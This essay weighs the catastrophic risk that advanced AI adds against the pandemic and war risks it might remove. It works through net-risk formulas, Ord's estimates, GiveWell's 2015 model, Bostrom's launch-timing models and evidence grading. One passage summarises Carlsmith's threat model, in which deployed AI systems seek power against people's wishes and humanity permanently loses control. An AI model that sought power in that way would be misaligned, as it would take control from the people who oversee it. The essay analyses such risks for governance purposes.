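# Weighing AI's Uncertain Protective Benefits Against the Risks It Adds

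## Do protective benefits count as much as direct risks?

Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and it might also help prevent one. Anyone deciding whether to build or release an AI system therefore has to estimate both how much danger it adds and how much it reduces the danger from pandemics, war or other causes. Philosophers, risk analysts and AI companies disagree about whether the second estimate deserves the same weight as the first.

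Suppose a developer reports that its next model will add one percentage point to the probability of a global catastrophe over the next twenty years. The developer also expects the model to help doctors catch outbreaks early and diplomats settle crises, which it estimates will reduce the risk from pandemics and war by two percentage points. On these figures, releasing the model reduces the overall risk by one percentage point, so a regulator who forbids it leaves people in greater danger. The question is whether the regulator may simply subtract one figure from the other.

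### The terms of the calculation

The *net change in risk* is the risk an AI decision adds minus the risk it removes, compared with not taking the decision. *Added risk* is the increase in the probability of catastrophe that the decision itself causes, which is one point in this case. *Background risk* is the danger people would face from other causes without the decision. A *protective benefit* is a reduction in some other danger that someone attributes to AI, and here the developer claims a reduction of two points. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophe.

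Only reductions in danger count as protective benefits. Higher incomes and new knowledge may be good reasons to build AI, but they should not be subtracted from the risks it adds. People easily confuse the two kinds of benefit. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) replaces knowledge with a protective benefit, presenting the same 2% as a risk accepted in the hope that AI will save people from other threats.

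The phrase "compared with not taking the decision" also needs a clear baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) advise regulators who set limits on dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, to consider the absolute increase that AI causes. A percentage can mislead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether to measure the increase from a world without today's AI systems or from one in which competitors have released theirs.

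The choice affects both of the developer's figures. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the rival will bring about much of both the one point and the two points anyway. A developer who assumes rivals will release similar models when estimating the harm, but assumes a world without AI when estimating the good, will get a flattering answer only because the two estimates use different baselines.

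### Why anyone counts protective benefits

People count protective benefits because there is no risk-free alternative to building AI. A country that gives up advanced AI still faces threats from nuclear weapons and from natural or laboratory-made pathogens. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but leaving the disease untreated carries a small daily risk that adds up over time.

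Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, uses the surgery comparison to answer writers who liken developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to Russian roulette. A patient who declines surgery is still in danger, unlike a person who declines to play Russian roulette.

The disease in this comparison, however, is mostly ordinary death. Bostrom counts the 170,000 people who die every day of illness, ageing and other causes. His calculations use the life expectancy of people alive today, and they often favour an early launch even when the risk from AI is high. In a note to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he has set aside how to minimise existential risk. The same form of argument could be applied to whether AI lowers the chance of catastrophe, but he does not answer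 that question.

Bostrom says a superintelligence with the right goals could advise on the consequences of large decisions, help states avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. But systems just short of that level might spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to cause a major war. If global death rates change sharply around the time such systems arrive, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall. The developer's one point and two points may therefore concern the same pathogens and the same wars, so a careful estimate has to show whether AI raises or lowers the risk from each.

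Research on the risks AI adds does not always weigh them against its protective benefits. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) trace paths by which present-day AI could make existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, for instance through an arms race that raises the chance of conflict between states. They grant that AI could also greatly reduce existential risk, but state that assessing the net effect is not their aim. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but a reader who knows only such work has not seen a comparable assessment of the benefits.

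Critics of the surgery comparison have mostly asked who the patient is. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent and ignores future generations. A reader's comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that the analysis lets a social planner decide when to operate and leaves out the patient's own preferences. Both objections are fair, but they concern who may decide and don't address the claim that refusing AI also has dangers.

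Häggström instead imagines a taxi driver who, held up by a rising drawbridge, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The risk is the same size as the developer's one percentage point, but the jump offers far less benefit than the operation does. A large enough protective benefit would make the risk worth taking, as it is in surgery, so developers have a strong reason to claim one.

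### Full credit, partial credit and no credit

Suppose the regulator believes both figures are the developer's honest best estimates. She can count the two points in full, in part, or not at all. Her choice determines whether the estimated net effect is beneficial or harmful.

| Position | Benefit counted | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 2 points | −1 point |
| Partial credit (a quarter, for illustration) | 0.5 points | +0.5 points |
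| No credit | 0 points | +1 point |

The best reason to give protective benefits full credit is that a person who dies in a pandemic loses as much as a person whom an AI system kills, and someone who faces both dangers has an interest in the total risk. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. By the same calculation, a net reduction of one percentage point in the risk of extinction would prevent 80 million expected deaths. Häggström distrusts such calculations when the probability is minute, but one per cent is not minute. If the developer's figures are right, a regulator who blocks the model because they discounted its benefit out of caution has made a very serious mistake.

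Some developers already reason this way about their own decisions. Anthropic says it aims to make sure that the benefits of its models outweigh their downsides for the world at large, and its policy calls for regular Risk Reports that explain whether the company believes those benefits justify the risks. The reports assess both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

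Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The company now focuses on the risk from the whole industry, because a careful developer that paused alone could let careless ones set the pace. This argument claims a protective benefit, since it assumes that one company's presence at the frontier would reduce the danger from the others. Anthropic says that the situation has not yet arisen, so the claim rests on a forecast.

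Even if counting protective benefits in full justifies one release, it does not justify a series of them. Häggström warns that someone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one model will presumably accept it again for the next, and for every competitor's models. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of survival falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. Protective benefits cannot accumulate in the same way, because the background risk from pandemics and war is finite, and a model cannot remove two percentage points of risk that an earlier model has already removed.

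Giving protective benefits partial credit appeals to people who accept all of this in principle but doubt the figures. An estimate of added risk may draw on tests of what a model can do. An estimate of the protective benefit usually depends on forecasting what hospitals, armies and governments will do with the model over years, and the forecast can be wrong at each step. In the developer's case, the release makes people less safe if less than half of the claimed benefit is real.

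The developer estimating the risks and benefits also wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies can exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimation to get the result they desire, "with an added veneer of plausibility". They are concerned with risk estimates that are too low, but when benefits are subtracted from risks, a company can also overstate the benefits. Google's 2018 principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, promised that where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The word "substantially" discounts the benefits by an unspecified amount, and Koessler and colleagues call the resulting limit very vague.

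The case for no credit starts from the idea that a person who endangers others cannot usually make up for it by helping somebody else. The philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) asked whether pairing an action that imposes a risk with one that removes an equal risk makes the conduct as a whole permissible. They answered "sometimes Yes, sometimes No". *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, their later reply to a critic, explains the difference using the example of motor boats that leak toxin into a river and endanger people downstream.

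Meg's boat trip raises the expected level of toxin in a river, but at the same time she runs a machine that extracts enough toxin from that river to cancel the increase, so she worsens nobody's prospects. Greg takes his boat out on the same river but runs his extractor in a different one. The two rivers together hold no more toxin than before, but people on the first river are now more likely to fall ill. Barry and Cullity do not see how Greg can justify this to those people by pointing to the people he has helped on the second river.

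A global catastrophe threatens everyone, so the developer's case is closer to Meg's than to Greg's. The match is imperfect because pandemics and wars do not threaten everyone equally. Someone who lives in a country with good hospitals and peaceful neighbours gains little from the two-point reduction in risk but still bears the full one-point increase.

The timing of protective benefits also matters. Barry and Cullity concede that people who offset their greenhouse gas emissions mostly do so after they emit. They consider the delay nearly harmless because the gases do their damage over more than a thousand years, so offsetting a year late leaves about a thousandth of the expected harm. An AI developer has no similar reason to treat delay as nearly harmless. If the danger begins on the day of release and the protection takes ten years to build, people bear the added risk for those ten years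 with little in return.

Another problem for Greg is that he could run his extractor and leave the motor boat at home. Some of the protection AI offers against pandemics may likewise be a *separable benefit*, one that people could have without the system that adds the risk. Barry and Cullity also accept only offsets that take greenhouse gas out of the air. In their view, paying other people not to emit does not cancel one's own emissions. A developer who expects to prevent other people's wars looks more like someone who pays others not to emit. It is debatable whether the distinction applies to AI.

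Regulators of other dangerous industries come close to the no-credit position, although they do consider benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the "risk" in a regulatory limit normally covers only harm, and regulators consider benefits earlier, when they choose how strict the limit should be. American aviation rules ask that the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear rules treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. When American nuclear regulators chose their own limits, they looked at the risks of coal, the competing source of electricity. Because the limit already accounts for the benefit, an operator who exceeds it cannot use lives saved elsewhere as a defense.

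No such limit exists yet for the developer's one point, so a regulator who refuses all credit has no other way to account for the benefit. Refusing all credit goes too far, because by the same reasoning a surgeon would count only the danger of an operation and never operate. The case against giving credit is strongest when the added risk and the protection fall on different people or at different times, or when the benefit can be separated from the risk.

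### The objection to any discount

The main objection to partial credit is that an expected value already accounts for uncertainty, because it averages the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A developer who thinks the model is equally likely to remove four points of risk or none will report a reduction of two. A regulator who then halves that figure because the benefit is uncertain may be counting the same doubt twice.

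Defenders of a discount give four grounds in reply:

- The estimate is noisy, and a very large claimed benefit is more likely than a modest one to owe its size to error.
- Its source may be biased, because the people who produce it want the project to go ahead.
- Many people are averse to unknown probabilities, and would rather act on a risk they can measure than on a benefit whose odds nobody knows.
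- Whoever imposes a risk on others has a moral duty towards them, which can include proving the benefit before claiming credit for it.

Evidence can do much to settle how noisy and biased an estimate is. It may also settle more of the wider disagreement than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what, and less in their values. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and the study did not specifically examine protective benefits.

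The moral duty is harder to settle with data. Häggström argues that before deploying a system, developers should have to show convincingly that its risk is small. A regulator who agrees with him may refuse to subtract the two points even if she thinks they are probably real.

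## Writing out the net change in risk

The regulator in the earlier example received two totals, one point of risk added and two points removed, with nothing to show how the developer had reached them. She can examine the second total only if the developer breaks it down by danger. For pandemics, for war and for any other danger on the list, the developer has to state how large the danger is without the new model, how much of it the model would remove if all went well, and how likely that is. Together these give a formula:

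Net change = *A* − (*B*₁ × *s*₁ × *q*₁ + *B*₂ × *s*₂ × *q*₂ + …)

*A* is the risk AI adds. *B* is the background risk from one other danger, *s* is the share of that danger AI would remove, and *q* is the probability that it does so. Subscripts distinguish the dangers, so *B*₁ might be the risk from pandemics and *B*₂ the risk from war.

The developer might have reached two points as follows. Without the model, the risk of global catastrophe over twenty years is four points from pandemics and five points from war. The developer gives the model an even chance of halving the pandemic risk and an even chance of cutting the war risk by two-fifths. The expected benefit is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 point for pandemics and 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 point for war.

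The regulator can now dispute specific estimates. If she thinks hospitals and governments are only half as likely to put the model to good use, both values of *q* fall to a quarter, the benefit falls to one point, and the net change is zero. The *break-even share* is the fraction of a claimed protective benefit that must be real for the net change to be zero. She finds it by dividing the added risk by the claimed benefit, and here it is one half.

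Every term has to cover the same period and the same outcome. A developer who counts only human extinction as added risk but every war that kills millions as background risk is subtracting one kind of event from another. Where AI makes a danger worse, the increase belongs in *A*, even if other uses of AI reduce the same danger. The evidence for *s* and *q* is usually much weaker than the evidence for *B*, but *B* alone limits how much protective benefit anyone can claim.

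### Background risk caps the benefit

Because neither *s* nor *q* can be larger than one, the protective benefit cannot exceed the total background risk, however capable the AI system is. A regulator can check a claimed benefit against this cap before she knows anything about the system.

To do so she needs figures for the background risk. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a widely used set in *The Precipice* (2020), estimating the probability that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. The table shows his estimates as McAleese (2022) reports them in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

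| Danger | Ord's estimate per century | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
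| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

Ord's estimates of existential risk from pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 3.4 percentage points per century, or about 0.7 points over twenty years if the risk is the same every year. A developer who claimed that an AI system would remove two points over that period would be claiming to remove almost three times the risk Ord estimates. Even if the system eliminated both dangers for those twenty years, it would not offset one point of added risk.

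The developer might answer that the two points refer to global catastrophes of every kind, including wars and plagues that humanity would recover from. Those are more likely than existential catastrophes, so the cap is higher. But the added risk would then also have to include recoverable disasters caused by AI, which would probably raise it above one point.

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them are three times too low, the twenty-year cap rises to about 2.1 points, and the developer's claim becomes possible if AI removes nearly all of the danger. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary from a writer who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, praises the book but calls a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject. Scientists have real data and fairly good models for asteroid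 strikes, but the commentary argues that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain for most of the larger entries in the table.

Some critics give much lower estimates. One puts the yearly probability that nuclear war causes human extinction at about six in a trillion. Over a century, that is more than a million times smaller than Ord's figure, although his also includes collapses that people survive. If the critic's estimate is right, an AI system that prevented all nuclear war would save a great many lives but barely reduce the risk of extinction.

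The same commentary says it is unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, in the first row of the table, covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also people who misuse AI and AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. Anyone who takes *A* from that row and *B* from the others needs to know, because otherwise they might count a nuclear war that starts because of AI twice, as an added risk and as part of the background risk that AI would remove.

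### A worked model from 2015

*Differential technological development*, a 2015 blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, contains an early attempt to calculate in full whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. GiveWell published the post to explain the thinking of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. If AI arrives earlier, researchers have less time to make it safe, but people also spend fewer years exposed to dangers that a safe AI could remove.

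The figures came from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 points from AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. It also assumed that once people have developed advanced AI safely, all other extinction risks become negligible. Each year sooner that AI arrives therefore removes about 0.165 points of risk from other causes.

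GiveWell calculated how much the speed-up would have to increase the risk from AI to cancel the gain, but did not try to estimate how large the increase would actually be. The risk would have to rise by 3.3% of its original value for a one-year speed-up, and by 33% for a ten-year speed-up.

It then gave an example in which twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of speed-up loses one twentieth of that improvement and so adds 0.125 percentage points of risk. In the formula, *A* is 0.125 and the benefit is 0.165, so the net change is about −0.04 points a year, which means that speeding up makes people slightly safer.

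The result depends heavily on the assumption that safe AI removes practically all other risk. If AI would remove less than about 76% of that risk (0.125 divided by 0.165), speeding up makes people less safe.

Three-quarters is a demanding standard, because *s* multiplied by *q* has to reach 0.76. The survey implies a 5% chance that AI causes extinction, in which case it protects nobody, so *q* can be at most 0.95. AI would then have to remove 80% of all other extinction risk whenever it turned out to be safe. If there is also a one-in-five chance that governments fail to use it well, *q* drops to 0.76, and AI would have to remove all of that other risk when it is both safe and used well.

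Several of the weaknesses GiveWell listed in the model concern this assumption. Nuclear weapons could still do enormous damage in a world with advanced AI, although biological weapons might become much less dangerous. If engineers would build advanced AI in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing (making things atom by atom) in 2060, bringing AI forward also does not reduce the risk from the later technology, because AI already arrives first. Risks from future technology are probably small today and largest at some later time, so spreading them evenly over 85 years is unrealistic.

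The estimate of added risk has other weaknesses. Nobody knows whether an extra year of preparation does more good early or late, or whether the returns diminish so fast that a year hardly matters. The survey's 5% already rests on unstated guesses about when AI will arrive and how ready people will be. The pace of progress may also determine which country gets advanced AI first and in what political climate. GiveWell had little confidence in the survey figures, left out every catastrophe short of extinction, and concluded that the net effect of faster progress was unclear.

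In a comment below the post, one reader, Brian Tomasik, used his own figures and put the risk from AI at nearly ten times all other risks combined. At that ratio, a one-year speedup does harm if it raises the risk from AI by as little as 0.12% of its value. GiveWell's example implies a rise of 2.5%. Tomasik added that less general AI might give small groups destructive power, which would make some of the other dangers worse.

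### What a year of delay is worth

McAleese asked the opposite question, whether delaying superintelligence would lower total existential risk. He used Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. A *step risk* comes all at once with a particular event, such as the first use of a dangerous technology. Delay lets state risks build up but gives people more time to prepare for a step risk.

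McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought it might take about fifty years to solve the problem of aligning such a system with human values, so each year of research would remove about one percentage point of risk. He compared this with the risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers, which by Ord's figures together add only about 0.003 points a year. On these estimates, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

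The comparison is much closer once it includes engineered pandemics and the other new technologies in Ord's table. McAleese put the combined risk from those three entries at about 8% this century, nearly as large as Ord's 10% for AI. He concluded that bringing superintelligence forward might reduce the total risk if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, and that delay would reduce it if they are small or shrinking. He preferred to slow all the dangerous technologies together and speed up the protective ones, which would avoid having to choose between hastening and delaying superintelligence.

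Ord's figures and GiveWell's can go into the same calculation. The table shows the effect of superintelligence arriving one year earlier, assuming that it removes all other existential risk and that this risk is spread evenly over the period. The middle row combines Ord's estimates with GiveWell's example, in which twenty years of research halve the risk from AI.

| Figures used | AI risk added (points) | Other risk removed (points) | Net change (points) | Break-even share |
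|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's example | 0.125 | 0.165 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| Ord's estimates in GiveWell's example | 0.25 | 0.08 | +0.17 | About 3 |
| McAleese's estimates | 1 | 0.08 | +0.92 | About 12 |

If the break-even share is above one, no protective benefit could offset the risk AI adds, because AI would have to remove more risk than exists. The share is above one on both Ord's and McAleese's figures, so a regulator who used either would not need to ask how good AI is at preventing pandemics. She would need to ask only if she used figures like GiveWell's, where the added risk is smaller than the cap.

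The estimates of other risk differ by a factor of two, while those of what a year of safety research achieves differ by a factor of eight and are less well supported. McAleese argued that a guess within a factor of ten was good enough, since existential risks differ by far more than that. This holds for his comparison with nuclear war and asteroids, where the gap is 300-fold. With the new technologies included, the gap is only twelvefold, and a tenfold error would nearly close it.

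### When to stop waiting

In 2021 Binder proposed that the best time to launch a superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the yearly probability of catastrophe from all other causes. Bostrom summarises this rule in a footnote.

Humanity comes through safely if it survives the other dangers until the launch and the launch then succeeds, so its chance of doing so is the product of those two probabilities. Another year of waiting reduces the first probability by a fraction *h*, the background hazard, and raises the second by a fraction *g*, because the system has become safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *g* is larger than *h*.

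Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch by a tenth each year. When that risk is 20%, a year's work lowers it to 18%. The chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, so waiting is well worth it. When the risk has fallen to 1%, another year raises the chance of success only from 99% to 99.1%. The gain now roughly equals the background hazard, so it is time to launch.

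In this simple form, a successful launch ends the background hazard completely. If AI removes only a share *e* of it, people still face a hazard of (1 − *e*) × *h* in every year after the launch, compared with *h* in each year before it. Waiting a year therefore adds a risk of *e* × *h*. If AI would remove half of the hazard in the example, waiting a year adds 0.05% instead of 0.1%, and people should wait until the launch risk is about 0.5%. If AI would remove none of it, any improvement in safety justifies waiting another year.

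The answer also depends on whose hazard the calculation uses. On the same assumptions about safety research, a government that sees a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war would launch AI once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that risk was near 1%.

More recent work does not assume that we know how fast safety improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. In the paper's main scenario, without safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety,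 the work takes at least 17 months.

In this scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and the permitted delay adds 12, so the regulator has 30 months. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan supposes. Gan based the scenario on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. McAleese and GiveWell differ by a factor of eight on this quantity.

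Gan also counts a risk that the simpler rule omits. AI systems already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month they operate, and slower development means more months at each level of capability. If dangerous systems keep running during a delay, *e* × *h* understates the risk that the delay adds.

### When the claimed benefit is very large

In all these calculations the cap keeps the benefit small, since a system that removes a two-point risk of catastrophe provides a benefit of at most two points. A moderate discount can therefore reverse the result. The benefit can be much larger in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the source of the surgery comparison, because he measures years of life, and a system that cures ageing could add centuries to every life.

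His simplest model allows two choices, to launch a superintelligence at once or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

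(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%. If a successful launch raised people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

Someone who doubts that a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life can include that doubt in the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that it would, and suppose that people otherwise live out their usual 40 years. Expected life after a successful launch is then 1,400 × *p* + 40 × (1 − *p*), and the tolerable risk falls as *p* falls.

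| Probability of the 1,400 years | Expected years after a successful launch | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 176 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 54 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 41 | 3% |

A sceptic who gives radical life extension a 1% chance would still have to accept a 25% risk that everyone dies. In GiveWell's example, by comparison, cutting the benefit by a quarter was enough to reverse the answer. A claimed benefit 35 times larger than what people have now can be discounted very heavily without reversing the answer, so a developer who wants a favourable result gains more by claiming an enormous benefit than by making the claim credible.

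Most of Bostrom's paper deals with when to launch, so the 97% is not his recommendation. His basic timing model follows the same logic as Binder's rule, except that the yearly hazard is the average person's risk of death from any cause, which he sets at 2.5%. If safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, under his formula it is best to launch as soon as that risk is below about 19%. Binder's rule, with a background hazard of 0.1%, gave a threshold of about 1%. Almost all of the difference comes from counting ordinary deaths as part of the danger that AI would remove.

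Some of that protection may be available without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without it, people could reasonably wait much longer to launch. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in fifty years, after far more safety research. Valuing future years less than present ones can also change the best time to launch. If the launch risk is 50% and safety never improves, launching at once is best in his basic model, but never launching is best when future years are discounted by 3% a year.

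Bostrom's analysis considers only people alive today, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could make matters worse. Such a pause might, for example, move development to less careful countries or prolong people's exposure to dangers from existing AI systems.

Häggström does not think these limits excuse the paper. He argues that Bostrom can disown the conclusions as the output of one moral perspective, but is still responsible for choosing to publish that perspective first. Apart from the question of consent, Häggström's main complaint is that the model leaves out what people want. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to a thousand, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would think the question mad.

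A defender of the model could reply that people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. He admits that it would be hard to find out what everyone prefers and put it into such a model. He is only guessing at the answers, but in doing so he identifies an assumption that we cannot test with the life-expectancy figures. Someone may reasonably refuse a gamble that increases the average length of life, and Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When Bostrom adds some risk aversion to the model, waiting times generally become somewhat longer.

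Häggström's other objection concerns people who are not yet born. Bostrom suggests that, among the living, concern for grandchildren and concern for elderly parents roughly cancel out. But many people also care whether there will be any later generations, which extinction would prevent.

The go/no-go model shows how much this matters. Suppose a living person values the survival of later generations as much as 10,000 extra years of life, and assume for now that only AI threatens those generations. The launch is then worthwhile if (1 − *x*) × 11,400 is greater than 10,040, so the highest tolerable risk drops from 97% to 12%. If the person values later generations at 100,000 years, it drops to about 1%.

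With enough weight on the future, longer lives for the present generation hardly affect the result. The launch is then worthwhile only if it lowers the total probability of existential catastrophe, so the cap on AI risk applies again. If other dangers carry an 8% risk and AI would remove all of it, the risk from AI must be below 8%. If AI would remove half, the limit is about 4%.

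## Testing each claim and grading its evidence

The break-even share is how much of a claimed benefit has to be real. To find out how much of it is real, a regulator has to examine the claims one at a time, and she has to examine claims about danger in the same way as claims about protection. For each claim, she writes out the steps by which the AI decision would lead to the outcome and names the evidence for each step. She then asks whether the opposite outcome is just as plausible, and whether people could have the benefit without the decision.

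### Writing the causal chain

The developer in the running example gave its model an even chance of halving the risk from pandemics. Suppose the model would do so by designing a vaccine soon after a new pathogen appears. At least four things then have to go right. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Evidence the regulator would want |
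|---|---|---|
| The model designs a vaccine that works in the laboratory | 0.9 | Tests against known viruses |
| The vaccine proves safe and effective in people | 0.6 | Success rates of earlier vaccines in clinical trials |
| Regulators approve it and factories make enough in time | 0.6 | Timetables from earlier epidemics |
| Enough people take it to stop the pandemic | 0.5 | Vaccination rates in earlier epidemics |

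The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.16. If the regulator uses 0.16 instead of the developer's 0.5, the estimated benefit for pandemics falls from one percentage point to about 0.3. If the estimated benefit from preventing war shrinks in the same proportion, the total benefit is about 0.65 points. The release, which seemed to make people safer, would then add about 0.35 points of risk overall.

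A model that never failed at the first step would raise the chain's result only from 0.16 to 0.18. If nearly everyone were persuaded to take the vaccine, raising the last step to 0.9, the result would rise to 0.29.

The later steps are also hard for AI to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects slower gains in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. Approval can also add delays that faster vaccine design would not shorten. In the paper's example, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

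### The bias in long chains

Many forecasters distrust this kind of multiplication because it tends to give answers that are too low. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the result. Ten steps that each seem 90% likely have a combined probability of only about 35%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded. If a vaccine has passed its trials in time to matter, the country probably has competent regulators and hospitals, and the remaining steps are more likely to succeed than they looked at the start. Raising the last two probabilities in the table to 0.8 and 0.7 nearly doubles the result, to 0.30.

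A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as the model helping doctors find a treatment. If that route also had a 16% chance of stopping the pandemic and was independent of the vaccine, the chance that at least one worked would be about 30%. But a treatment, like a vaccine, needs approval, factories and willing patients. If both routes depend on the same last two steps, the chance is about 24%.

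All of this applies equally to estimates of the risk AI adds. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that by 2070 people would lose control of AI systems and suffer an existential catastrophe as a result. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65%).
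- They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use seek power against people's wishes and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He warned about the biases just described and called this figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also pointed out that shortening the argument can hide how many separate things have to happen.

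The number of steps in the argument may matter less than what people believe about each one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used a version with only three premises. Carlsmith's estimate for that version was still about 5%. Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Carlsmith had deliberately kept his long and short versions consistent, so their agreement does not prove that the long one was free of bias. But he and Soares used the same three premises, so the gap between 5% and 77% must come from disagreement about AI.

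The choice of outcome can also affect the estimate. Another review, *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that Carlsmith's framing may push readers towards low estimates of risk, because it focuses on how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Someone who listed everything needed to reach that safe state and multiplied their probabilities would probably get a low probability of safety.

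A regulator who raises the vaccine estimate to correct for this bias therefore has to consider raising the estimate of AI risk too. If both are too low by the same factor, the break-even share does not change. She can also estimate each outcome without dividing it into steps, and look for the reason if the result is far from the step-by-step estimate.

### Gains that shrink along a real chain

Software is one of the few fields where researchers can observe the effect of AI at each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents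 that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

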